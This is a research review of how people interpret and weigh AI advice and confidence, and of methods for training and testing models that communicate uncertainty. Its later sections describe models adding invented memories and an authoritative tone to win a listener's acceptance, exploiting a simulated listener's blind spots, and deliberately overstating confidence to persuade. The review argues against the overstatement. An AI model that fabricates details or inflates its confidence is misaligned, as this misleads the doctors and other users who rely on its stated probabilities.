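- When people were nearly certain and the AI disagreed, they moved a lot. Those who started at 10% or less went from an average of 2.5% to 31.8% after reading "Over 21".
- When people leaned only slightly against the recommendation, they moved by about 8 points.

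The advice helped a little. The share of people's beliefs on the right side of 50% rose from 61.8% before the advice to 66.2% after it. The AI was on the right side 76.3% of the time, and 91% of participants would have done better by simply following its advice.

The researchers told about half of the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, which was better than most humans. In every round, these participants also saw how often it was right about people over 21 (83%) and under 21 (70%). This information made little difference to how far the AI's advice moved them. One reason may be that the other half had already guessed well. At the end, they put the AI's accuracy at 67% on average, compared with 68% among those who had seen the figures. People who thought the AI was more accurate did give its advice more weight, so accuracy figures might have more effect on users who start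 with a badly mistaken view of its accuracy.

### Why Bayes' rule fits these moves badly

Economists often describe imperfect updating with a distorted version of Bayes' rule:

new odds = (own odds)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

Here, d is the weight people give their own view and b is the weight they give the AI. If both are 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The AI recommended "Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, so the strength of that recommendation is 82.5 ÷ 30, or 2.75. Kovach and colleagues estimated b at 0.51 and d at 0.78, and found a slight additional lean toward "Over 21".

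Because the rule multiplies odds, it predicts small moves for people who are nearly certain and large ones for people in the middle. But when the AI contradicted participants, those who were nearly certain moved more than those in the middle. Two other models fit their average behavior better. Under the contraction rule, people move a fixed fraction of the way toward a belief that represents the recommendation. For "Over 21", the best fit was 30% of the way toward a belief of 85%. Under inertial updating, people first check whether they already agree. If they are at 50% or above when the AI says "Over 21", they don't move. Otherwise, they move 56% of the way toward 50%.

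Here is what each model predicts after "Over 21", calculated from the fitted values:

| Belief before | People's average | Exact Bayes | Distorted Bayes | Contraction | Inertial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 32% | 7% | 10% | 27% | 29% |
| 45% | about 53% | 69% | 62% | 57% | 48% |
| 95% | about 95% | 98% | 95% | 92% | 95% |

The two rival models each captured about 91% of the predictable variation in people's average answers, compared with 42% for distorted Bayes. But when the researchers fitted the three models to each participant separately, distorted Bayes fit best for 38% of them, more than either rival model. Since people usually didn't change their answers, the average jump from 2.5% to 32% probably mixes some who kept their first answer with others who changed their minds completely. Participants also took only about four seconds to give their first answer, so some of those who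 said 2.5% may not have held that belief very firmly.

### Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities

The AI advisor used by the radiologists mentioned earlier did state probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. Some radiologists read the same X-rays both with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how each doctor's belief changed. In most cases, these two readings were at least two weeks apart or the one with the AI came second. Five experienced chest specialists provided the reference diagnoses.

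The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities brought their answers 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's advice improved their answers when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but made them worse when its probability was in the middle of the range.

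In the distorted-Bayes model that fit best, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88. At a weight of 0.26, evidence that should multiply the odds of disease by 10 multiplies them by only 1.8.

The radiologists' more harmful mistake was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, when both had looked at the same X-ray. Underweighting the advice can't explain why it sometimes made their assessments worse, because a doctor who adjusts an assessment too little in the right direction still does better than one who doesn't adjust it at all.

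Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a doctor puts one patient's chance at 20% while an AI puts it at 30%. The AI's estimate is well above the base rate, so if it rests on independent evidence, it should multiply the doctor's odds by 3.9 and raise the doctor's estimate to 49%. A doctor who weighted the AI's estimate as the radiologists did would still end up at about 30%. But if the doctor and the AI both noticed the same faint shadow, the AI's estimate adds almost no information, and the doctor should stay near 20%. In the experiment, radiologists' probabilities rose on average when the AI's was between 20% and 60%, and their accuracy fell.

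The two mistakes partly offset each other, since a doctor who gives the AI little weight also double-counts less. Persuading doctors to trust the AI more could therefore make their judgments worse in uncertain cases, unless they also learn to allow for the overlap. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, as things stood, most cases were best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hadn't seen its prediction.

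These estimates describe the average radiologist. Individuals varied a lot, and 48% of them improved with the AI. The researchers didn't ask what the radiologists thought the AI's numbers meant, so some of the apparent underweighting could be misreading, though probably not much, because the AI stated its probabilities as figures.

### Learning how accurate an AI is

How much weight to give advice depends on how accurate the advisor is, and users of a real system often have to learn its accuracy from experience. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how quickly people learn it. They scripted an AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each task, 240 people went through ten rounds. After each round, they found out whether the AI had been right, then estimated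 the probability that it would be right next time.

To work out how far people should change their beliefs, the researchers asked them what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. These responses show how firmly someone holds a belief. For example, a person who is at 60%, as firmly as if they had seen ten of the AI's answers, should go up to 7/11, or 64%, after a right answer and down to 6/11, or 55%, after a wrong one. On average, people moved about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, with estimates from 47% to 52% depending on how the researchers handled inconsistent responses.

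The average suggesting that people learn at half speed combines many rounds in which beliefs didn't change with fewer rounds in which they changed substantially. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that 67.3% of reported beliefs didn't change at all from one round to the next. Those that did change moved, on average, about 95% of the Bayesian distance. This doesn't prove that people update correctly whenever they update, because the calculation leaves out the rounds in which they should have changed their beliefs and didn't.

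People may also change their belief without changing their answer. Someone who answers only in multiples of ten can't report a rise from 60% to 64%. But rounding is unlikely to explain every unchanged answer. Participants who never changed their answer in any task started about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy and finished just as far away, while the others got to within 21 points on average.

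A user who adjusts their trust a little after every answer will reach the right level with enough experience. For users who don't react to single answers, Biswas and colleagues suggest that designers show a running summary, such as "8 of 10 answers verified this session", though they haven't tested whether this works.

People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. If they finished one task with a belief 10 points higher, they started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a failure to start afresh. Some carry-over seems reasonable, since a system that does one job well is often good at others, but in this experiment it could mislead someone who moved from the picture task to the grammar task.

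People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether they let it answer for them. Among people who held the same belief about the AI, those who were more confident in themselves delegated less. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly found that each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of accepting an AI answer that conflicted with the participant's own. Participants in that experiment knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answers.

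### When calibrated confidence is still hard to use

A person can read an AI's calibrated probability correctly, respond to it sensibly, and still make worse decisions than the information allows. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) traces this to a poor fit between the AI's confidence and the person's own.

Suppose a doctor and an AI assess 200 patients, and the doctor should treat anyone who is more likely than not to be ill. These invented figures show how many in each group are ill:

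| | AI says 40% | AI says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor thinks illness unlikely | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Doctor thinks illness likely | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| All patients | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's opinion is also informative: 55 of the patients in the "likely" row are ill, compared with 45 in the "unlikely" row. But when the doctor thinks illness is likely, patients are ill more often if the AI's estimate is 40% than if it is 60%. This could happen if both the doctor and the AI mistake old scars on an X-ray for signs of illness.

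The best policy is to treat patients when exactly one of the doctor and the AI points to illness, which gets 150 of the 200 decisions right. No sensible doctor would follow it, because it means treating a patient at 40% and refusing a similar one at 60%. The best policy without such reversals is to treat when at least one of them points to illness, which gets 140 right.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence human-aligned if, whenever the AI and the person are both at least as confident in one case as in another, the outcome is at least as likely in the first case. They prove that some sensible policy is then the best possible one. If the outcome is sometimes less likely instead, they prove that the size of these reversals limits the potential loss.

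One way to achieve this is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. The AI in the example would show 10% or 80% for patients the doctor thinks are unlikely to be ill, and 70% or 40% for the others. A doctor who treated everyone above 50% would get all 150 decisions right. The AI needs the doctor's opinion as an input. The doctor should then replace that opinion with the AI's number, because combining the two would count the doctor's opinion twice.

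The 2023 paper tested the idea on existing data from 471 people, who dated paintings, spotted sarcasm, recognized cities and guessed incomes. People with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only on the city task, where the alignment was nearly perfect. But the four tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers advised caution.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. They then saw a calibrated AI's probability of red and could change their guess. The researchers influenced which cards people saw so that participants' confidence fit the AI's well in two groups and badly in a third. When people's first guess wasn't the best one, those in the two well-aligned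 groups switched to the best guess more often than those in the third, by at least 15 percentage points.

The groups saw different cards, however, so the AI's alignment may not explain the whole difference. A fourth group provides a cleaner test of recalibration because it saw the same mix of cards as the badly aligned group, but with AI probabilities that the researchers had adjusted to match people's confidence. Recalibration raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 points. It had reduced the largest reversal only from 20 points to 12, so a more thorough version might help more.

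Alignment may also make good policies easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that a learner can use perfect alignment to find the best policy more efficiently. In data from two human studies, assuming perfect alignment still helped when the real alignment was somewhat weaker.

### Misread or underweighted?

A doctor who misreads an AI's probability can end up with the same belief as one who understands it but gives it too little weight. The direct way to tell these cases apart is to ask doctors what probability they think the AI meant. If an experimenter can't ask, they can give some doctors the probability in words and others the same probability as a number. If the doctors who get the number end up much closer to the belief that the evidence justifies, the others probably misread the words. If the format makes no difference, the doctors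 are more likely to be giving the advice too little weight, or to have a reason for discounting it, such as evidence they share with the AI.

The doctor who misread the message needs clearer wording, and a number beside the claim will often be enough. Clearer wording won't help the doctor who gave the message too little weight. Overstating the AI's confidence might move that doctor to the right belief, but it would mislead anyone who believes the number as stated.

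Telling people how accurate the AI is has done little so far to correct underweighting. It didn't change how people updated in the face experiment, and the radiologists underweighted the AI even after seeing performance figures and 50 example cases. The radiologists had also learned that the AI used only the X-ray, but they still treated its evidence as independent of their own. Kovach and colleagues suggest telling people how informative the AI is on the particular case and how far its evidence overlaps with theirs, which would address both mistakes.

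## How can a model be trained to leave listeners with the right belief?

A developer can train a model to communicate its uncertainty better by aiming for either of two targets. The first is faithful wording, where the confidence an answer expresses matches the model's internal confidence. The second is a correct belief in the listener, where the probability they give a claim after reading the answer should match how often such claims are true.

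### Two targets that can pull apart

Suppose a doctor asks a model for a diagnosis, and it names Condition A in 18 of 20 repeated answers. Its internal confidence is then 90%, but diagnoses like this one are right only 60% of the time. Training the model to match its wording to its internal confidence rewards it for writing "almost certainly Condition A", whereas training it on the listener's belief rewards a message that leaves the doctor 60% confident in the diagnosis.

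The targets also need different data. A developer needs only more samples from the same model to check whether the wording is faithful, so the check works even on questions that nobody has answered. To score a belief, the developer needs the true answer and a listener. People are too slow and expensive to judge every draft that training produces, so another language model usually simulates the listener.

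Yona and colleagues defend faithful wording as a form of honesty. With such wording, "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, whether or not the answer is right. That is useful to a user, but the doctor mainly wants to know whether the patient has Condition A, and faithful wording is only as good a guide to that as the model's internal confidence.

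### Training on whether a listener accepts the answer

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models on a simulated listener's decisions to accept or reject their answers. The method has five steps:

1. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answers each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times, with a prompt that asks it to express its confidence.
2. A program checks each answer against the answer key, then replaces the answer in the text with a placeholder.
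3. A simulated listener, also Mistral-7B, reads the masked response and gives a probability of accepting it. Anything above 0.66, the median, counts as acceptance.
4. The program compares responses to the same question and marks the better one in each pair.
5. The researchers train the speaker on about 14,000 of these pairs. They use direct preference optimization, which makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely.

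The researchers hid the answers because the listener had trouble ignoring its prior knowledge, even when told to. Without them, it had to rely more on how sure the response sounded.

The order of preference in step 4 is:

right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted

The order therefore ranks a wrong answer that the listener accepts as the worst outcome. It treats a right answer that the listener accepts at 0.67 the same as one it accepts at 0.99, so it can teach a model to distinguish answers worth accepting from doubtful ones, but not a 70% claim from a 95% one.

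LACIE training raised the AUC of the simulated listener's judgments on new trivia questions from 0.54 to 0.74 for Mistral-7B. A comparison model, trained to prefer right answers without regard to the listener, reached 0.58. The LACIE model also gave no answer to about 25% of the questions, up from less than 1% before training, although every response in its training data contained an answer.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then showed responses to 100 questions to five people, who had to accept or reject what they thought were a teammate's answers in a trivia game. After leaving out the questions that people could answer themselves, the researchers had these results:

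| | Before training | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Remaining responses, rejected | 10 | 24 |
| Total | 79 | 78 |

People accepted about half as many wrong answers as before and almost as many right ones. The drop in wrong answers accepted is statistically significant, but the test used fewer than 80 items per model and only five annotators. Some of the drop may also come from the trained model's "I don't know" responses, which are easy to reject. Because people could only accept or reject answers, the test can't show whether any of them ended up with the right probability.

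### Training on the listener's forecast

Band and colleagues trained a model on the probabilities that a simulated reader forms, so the reward can differ between 70% and 95%. They started with Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, and had it write paragraphs that could contain many claims.

The researchers first taught Llama to express confidence. They sampled several paragraphs on the same topic and had Claude 2 summarize them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs had one band as the answer and 5% had another, the summary would give the first band about 90% confidence. They then trained Llama on these summaries so that it could write such a paragraph in one attempt.

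The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text, receives a score for it, and becomes more likely to produce text that scores well. A program takes a trivia question with a known answer and turns it into a request for a paragraph. After the model writes the paragraph, one small language model lists every answer the text suggests, and another gives each a probability. Together they act as the simulated reader. The score is:

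reward = log(probability the reader gives the true answer) − λ × |1 − sum of the reader's probabilities| − β × log(new model's probability of the text ÷ starting model's probability of the text)

The first term is the log score. The λ term keeps the reader's probabilities adding up to one. The β term penalizes text that the starting model was unlikely to write, which makes it harder for training to exploit quirks of the simulated reader.

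To see what the log score rewards, suppose the patient has either Condition A or Condition B, and ignore the other two terms:

| Reader's probability for A | Reward if A is right | Reward if A is wrong | Average if A is right 60% of the time | Average if A is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.98 | −0.33 |
| 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 | −0.55 |

The stronger message gains 0.41 when A is right and loses 1.39 when A is wrong, so it is better on average only if A is right more than about 77% of the time.

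The log score also rewards mentioning plausible alternatives. One test request was about what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, and the correct answer was the silencer. The trained model gave the Maxim gun 50%, the silencer 25% and the machine gun 25%. If a reader adopted these numbers, the reward would be −1.39, even though the leading guess was wrong. A comparison model named only the Maxim machine gun, so a trusting reader would put no probability on the true answer and the score would be negative infinity.

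The results below are the reader's ECE (lower is better). The comparison model is also Llama 2 7B, trained with reinforcement learning to give correct answers but not to express confidence.

| Test | Comparison model | After training on summaries | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, human readers | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Jeopardy questions | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Science exam questions | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
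| Biomedical questions | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Biographies | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Only the first row uses data from people. The next three use a simulated reader, and for the biographies a language model extracted the confidence of each claim. The model being evaluated was trained only on trivia, so the improvement clearly carried over to other subjects. But the average error on biomedical questions is still 34 points, which is far too large for anyone who wants to rely on the numbers.

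The training didn't reduce accuracy. With human readers, accuracy was 60% for both the comparison model and the fully trained one. On the biographies, it rose from 40% to 47%, partly because the trained model made vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

Most of the improvement came from training on summaries, before the simulated reader was involved. This stage teaches faithful wording, since the confidence statements in the summaries reflect how often the model repeats a claim. With human readers, it accounts for about five-sixths of the fall in ECE. Reinforcement learning seems to have helped further, but the confidence intervals for the two stages overlap slightly in the human test. The contribution of reinforcement learning is clearest on the science questions, where it accounts for nearly half of the total improvement.

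Many of the model's confidence statements were percentages, which are easy to interpret. Band and colleagues point out that their experiment does not show how closely people and simulated readers agree on vaguer phrases.

### Training only the speaker

Many newer methods don't involve a listener in training. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each training question ten times and checked how many of the other nine answers were compatible with each one. If seven were, they set the confidence at 78%, and a second model rewrote the answer to include "quite likely". They then trained the original model on the rewritten answers.

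The phrases come from Vogel and colleagues' review of how people interpret probability words, so the method assumes an average listener. It may also produce sentences that sound strange. When asked about a film's director, one trained model gave its best guess as "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director".

For OLMo2 13B, the faithfulness score (cMFG) rose from 0.52 to 0.78, and accuracy on three question sets fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. But a model that always sounded 50% certain could score 0.75, so the score alone is weak evidence that the wording follows the model's confidence.

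Hedges that a developer adds in advance can also go out of date. If further training teaches the model a fact, "I'm not sure" no longer matches the model's confidence in that fact. Yona and colleagues describe this problem and warn that a model may learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure, without using its internal confidence.

Reinforcement learning reduces the first problem because it can measure confidence afresh as the model changes. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, had models put a confidence score after every sentence. They rewarded scores that matched the model's internal confidence, along with correct answers and a few other qualities. The model also had to predict what share of its scores would be faithful. If a response was more faithful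 than the average attempt at the same question, training multiplied its advantage in faithfulness by

2 − (predicted share − actual share)²

A model that predicted 90% when the actual share was 60% would get a multiplier of 1.91, while a perfect prediction would get 2. The idea is that a model that can judge its own performance can improve it more easily. Another language model then turned the scores into words, so developers can change the style without repeating the training.

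These are the average results on ten sets of questions, using a revised faithfulness score that can't be compared with the 0.78 above:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Eikema and colleagues' method | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the multiplier | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With the multiplier | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| After turning scores into words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

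Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61 when given a prompt designed to improve their faithfulness. So a small model with this training can express its confidence more faithfully than much more capable models, although it has far less knowledge.

Human raters preferred the resulting wording to that of Eikema and colleagues' method at least 95% of the time on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. They judged the wording but didn't report what they believed after reading it.

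Other speaker-side methods compare the model's stated probability with the truth. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) subtracts a Brier penalty, based on the model's stated confidence, from the usual reward for correctness. If the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 60% confidence, the rewards are 0.84 and −0.36. The paper proves that the best possible model under such a reward is both accurate and calibrated. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trains a separate confidence readout directly.

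Listener-side training probably helps less when a model states a calibrated number beside each claim, because people understand numbers fairly well. It should help most with ordinary prose, where length, detail and tone affect how sure an answer sounds.

Some later work has trained speakers with simulated listeners for other purposes. To study language learning, *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) rewards a model for writing summaries that help a simulated listener answer questions. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) discusses speakers that plan several messages around a listener's changing beliefs. It notes that researchers had tested these speakers only on simulated listeners, which do not account for the possibility that the speaker has overlooked something.

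### Does training on beliefs reward persuasion?

A model rewarded for changing people's beliefs might learn to persuade rather than inform. Ordinary training on human ratings has this problem. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites research showing that raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct.

LACIE and the method from Band and colleagues avoid the simplest version of this problem because they also check whether the answer is correct, so persuading the listener of something false earns a bad score. Under the log score, even a true claim doesn't justify full confidence if similar claims are often false.

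But neither reward depends on how the model produced the listener's belief. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that language models often added invented memories to their answers, such as having seen a film in the theater. If a listener accepts a correct answer that includes an invented memory but rejects the same answer stated plainly, LACIE ranks the response with the invented memory higher.

The trained model added more details to its answers, and it sometimes took an authoritative tone when it was right. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered "December", gave its confidence as 100%, and added "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The researchers note that users may find this annoying.

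An authoritative tone, like the word "certainly", is informative if a model uses it only for answers that are nearly always right. But a doctor can't record a tone in a patient's notes or decide to check every diagnosis below a certain level of authoritativeness. And if the model uses the same tone on subjects where it is less reliable, the doctor has no stated probability to compare with the model's track record.

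A model could also learn to exploit the simulated listener's mistakes. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) warns of a similar risk in training against an AI judge with blind spots. Band and colleagues limit this risk by penalizing unlikely text, and their results with human readers suggest that it wasn't a serious problem for trivia.

Developers could also combine the two targets by penalizing any message whose stated confidence differs from the model's internal confidence, then using the simulated listener to choose the clearest of the remaining messages. They would still need to check the supporting details separately, because a message can accurately report the model's 70% confidence and still include a made-up memory. The model in the earlier example, with 90% internal confidence and 60% accuracy, would need better-calibrated internal confidence before this could work.

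### May a model overstate its confidence?

People often give an AI's advice too little weight. If a model is 70% sure and its listeners adjust their beliefs less than they should, it could make those beliefs more accurate by saying 90%.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this idea in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants did four kinds of task, such as dating paintings and recognizing cities, which Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also used in their 2023 paper. They marked an answer and their confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same slider, and could then move their answer. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, which was right about 80% of the time and fairly well calibrated. Participants changed their answers in only about half of cases.

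The researchers used these data to train a model of how people respond to advice, then used that model to find the most helpful distortion of the advisor's confidence. They considered distortions of this form:

shown log odds = α × true log odds + β

When α = 1, setting β to 0 leaves the advice unchanged, while setting it to 1 raises 60% to 80% and 90% to 96%, and the advisor never shows less than 73%. The best β was large, apparently because people ignored advice that didn't look confident enough.

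New participants then saw either the original or the distorted advice. In the United States, the distorted advice improved people's final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In Britain, where the researchers tested only two tasks, accuracy was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The benefit was larger on tasks where the advisor was more accurate. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant.

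This is good evidence that overstating confidence can help people choose the right answer when the advisor knows more than they do, but weaker evidence that their beliefs became more accurate. The experiment's other measure was people's average confidence in the right answer, with confidence in wrong answers counting against them. This isn't a proper scoring rule, because anyone who is right more than half the time does best by always claiming 100%. Someone already overconfident could therefore become more so and still get a better score.

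The best argument for overstating an AI's confidence is that the listener's belief matters more than the number on the screen. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest treating the distortion as a nudge, since people may not fully absorb what 70% means. They also point out that someone who knew exactly how a person used advice could correct for it perfectly, which would mean understating the confidence shown to people who trust the AI too much. But they acknowledge that their AI can mislead users, and say the method isn't currently suitable for practical use.

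One difficulty is that listeners differ. Suppose three doctors start at 50% and the model's true confidence is 70%. One gives its evidence a weight of 0.26, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did on average. To bring this doctor to 70%, the model has to say 96%:

| Weight the doctor gives the AI | Belief if the AI says 70% | Belief if the AI says 96% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 55% | 70% |
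| 0.5 | 60% | 83% |
| 1 | 70% | 96% |

The exaggeration helps the most skeptical doctor and harms the other two. It nearly triples the average squared distance from 70% across all three doctors. The doctor who trusts the AI and reads its numbers correctly ends up furthest from 70%.

A doctor can also be partly justified in underweighting an AI's advice when both rely on the same evidence, such as an X-ray. A model that exaggerates to overcome this caution would make the doctor count that evidence twice.

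Listeners may also discover that the model exaggerates. Vodrahalli and colleagues never told participants which answers were right, and they assumed that people wouldn't change how they used the advice. But a doctor who uses the same system every day could notice that diagnoses at "96%" are right only 70% of the time. If the doctor learns to read 96% as 70%, the model would have to exaggerate more to get the same effect. It would soon be unable to, because a claim that deserves 96% would need a number indistinguishable from 100%.

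The doctor might also stop trusting the system altogether. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) assumes that people's view of an AI's calibration shapes their trust, which affects whether they take its advice. If so, exaggeration could eventually make people underweight the AI's advice even more.

Correcting a misreading is different from exaggerating. If a model is 70% sure and its listeners take "likely" to mean 60%, it can use a stronger phrase that they take to mean 70%, and they will understand its confidence correctly. If it instead says 96% to overcome their reluctance, it misleads them about its confidence in the hope that they will reach the right belief about the patient. That seems hard to defend, especially when they might also use the number for something else, such as deciding which diagnoses to check. It would also break the rule in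 Anthropic's constitution against conveying more confidence than the model has.

An advisor can deal with underweighting honestly. It can state 70% and, as Kovach and colleagues suggest, explain how far its evidence overlaps with the doctor's. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez instead recalibrate the AI for each level of the person's confidence. This changes the number, but the new number still matches how often the claim is true.

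Listeners can also be trained. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) proposes calibrating people's confidence in their own judgment, after finding that people with more appropriate self-confidence also relied on the AI more appropriately. A doctor who overrates their own diagnosis will give too little weight to an AI's 70%, however well it is worded. Feedback on the doctor's past accuracy may correct this without changing what the AI says.

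## How should an AI advisor be tested on real listeners?

Most of these training methods use simulated readers or no reader at all, so a laboratory still has to test what people understand from the finished model's answers. One experiment could measure each step from an assigned probability to a reader's decision, using cases where the laboratory knows the right answer.

### A test with invented wells

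Each listener makes decisions about eight fictional wells. A computer has randomly determined whether each well is contaminated, with a probability of 10%, 30%, 70% or 90% and two wells at each level. The model receives that probability and some background about the well, then writes a short report.

The laboratory tells listeners, truthfully, that about half of such wells are contaminated and that the AI knows the chance the computer used. Listeners have no evidence of their own, so anyone who takes a report to mean 70% should also believe the chance is 70%.

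The laboratory randomly assigns each listener to one of four arms:

| Arm | Report on a well with a 70% chance |
|---|---|
| Model's own wording | "The well is probably contaminated." |
| Bare number | "There is a 70% chance that the well is contaminated." |
| Combined format | "The well is probably contaminated (70% chance)." |
| No uncertainty | "The well is contaminated." |

The rest of the report should be the same in every arm, because people find longer explanations more convincing. In the first arm, the model should write under the same instructions as in the real product, since a special prompt that asks for careful hedging would test a model that no customer uses.

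For each well, the listener first decides whether to buy a filter. They start with $2 and lose it if the well is contaminated and they haven't bought one. The filter costs $0.40, $1 or $1.60, chosen at random, so buying it pays on average when the chance of contamination is above 20%, 50% or 80%, respectively. The listener then estimates how likely contamination is, and what chance the AI meant to convey. The decision comes first because asking for percentages could make people work out a number for a phrase they would otherwise have left vague.

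The price has to vary because many misreadings don't change a decision. Someone who takes the 70% report to mean 85% still decides correctly at the two lower prices, but at $1.60 they buy a filter that saves them only $1.40 on average.

### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Interpreted and assigned probability, bare-number arm | carelessness and trouble with the answer scale |
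| Own wording and bare number | the extra error from the model's wording |
| Combined format and bare number | the effect of adding a word |
| Own wording and no uncertainty | whether the hedges convey anything |
| Interpreted probability and adopted belief, same listener | disbelief, or too little weight on the advice |
| Decisions by listeners with the same belief | how people handle costs and risk |

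Danz and colleagues found that people make mistakes even when they only have to repeat a number, so the bare-number arm serves as a baseline for the others. If 35% of listeners badly misjudge the model's own wording and 20% badly misjudge the bare number, the wording accounts for about 15 percentage points of the failure rate.

The baseline also helps interpret the filter decisions. A cautious person may pay $1.60 despite believing exactly 70%. Random assignment should put about as many cautious people in each arm, so any extra purchases in the own-wording arm probably come from the wording.

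The arm without uncertainty shows what people assume when they read a plain claim. If they take "The well is contaminated" to mean 80% and "The well is probably contaminated" to mean 78%, adding "probably" has conveyed almost no extra uncertainty.

In this test, the model doesn't have to work out how uncertain it is. A second round should therefore use real questions, with the model's internal confidence as the reference number.

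### How many listeners?

Suppose the laboratory wants to detect a 5-point difference between two arms in the average interpreted probability, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (two-sided), and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one. If each listener reads one report, the usual formula is

listeners per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 5² ≈ 250

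The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the difference to 2.5 points quadruples the number to about 1,000.

If each listener reads eight reports, the laboratory needs fewer people, but not eight times fewer. Someone who reads "probably" as 85% in the first report will tend to read it high in the others too. If ρ is the correlation between one person's errors on different reports, and m is the number of reports, the required number is multiplied by

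(1 + (m − 1) × ρ) ÷ m

| Design | Listeners per arm |
|---|---|
| one report each | 250 |
| one report each, corrected for three comparisons between arms | 335 |
| eight reports each, ρ = 0.4 | 120 |
| any number of reports each, ρ = 0.4 | at least 100 |

An analyst who treated the 960 answers from 120 people as independent would make the margin of error look about half its true size. (Readings pulled toward 50% would also cancel if the analyst averaged the raw gaps at 30% and 70%. The analyst should therefore count a gap as negative whenever it goes toward 50%.)

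Showing each person both formats can reduce the number of people needed, because comparing a person's reports cancels out their personal habits. With one report per person in each format and a correlation (ρ) of 0.4 between the two, about 150 people would be enough in total, compared with 500 split between separate arms. But someone who has seen the model use numbers may read its words differently afterwards.

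*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) reanalyzes Rel-A.I., a study in which 50 people read the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The published results give only group averages, so the reanalysis has to assume how strongly each person's choices are correlated. With no correlation, 10 of the 30 differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, would be statistically clear. With a correlation of 0.3, 14 would be. A laboratory should therefore publish every listener's answers, with names removed.

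Reports vary too. If the model writes only one report for the 70% wells, the result may apply only to that report's wording, however many people read it. Suppose the average reading varies between reports with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that this variation is included in the 20 points above. If 250 listeners share 20 reports, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect rises from 5 points to about 7. With 125 reports, each read by two people, it rises only to 5.2. Two readers per report also let the laboratory distinguish badly chosen wording, which misleads both readers, from disagreement between them.

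Finding out which listeners misunderstand takes many more people. To test whether the model's wording lowers scores by 5 points more among people with weak numerical skills than among everyone else, the laboratory would need about 1,000 listeners per arm, even if the two groups were the same size.

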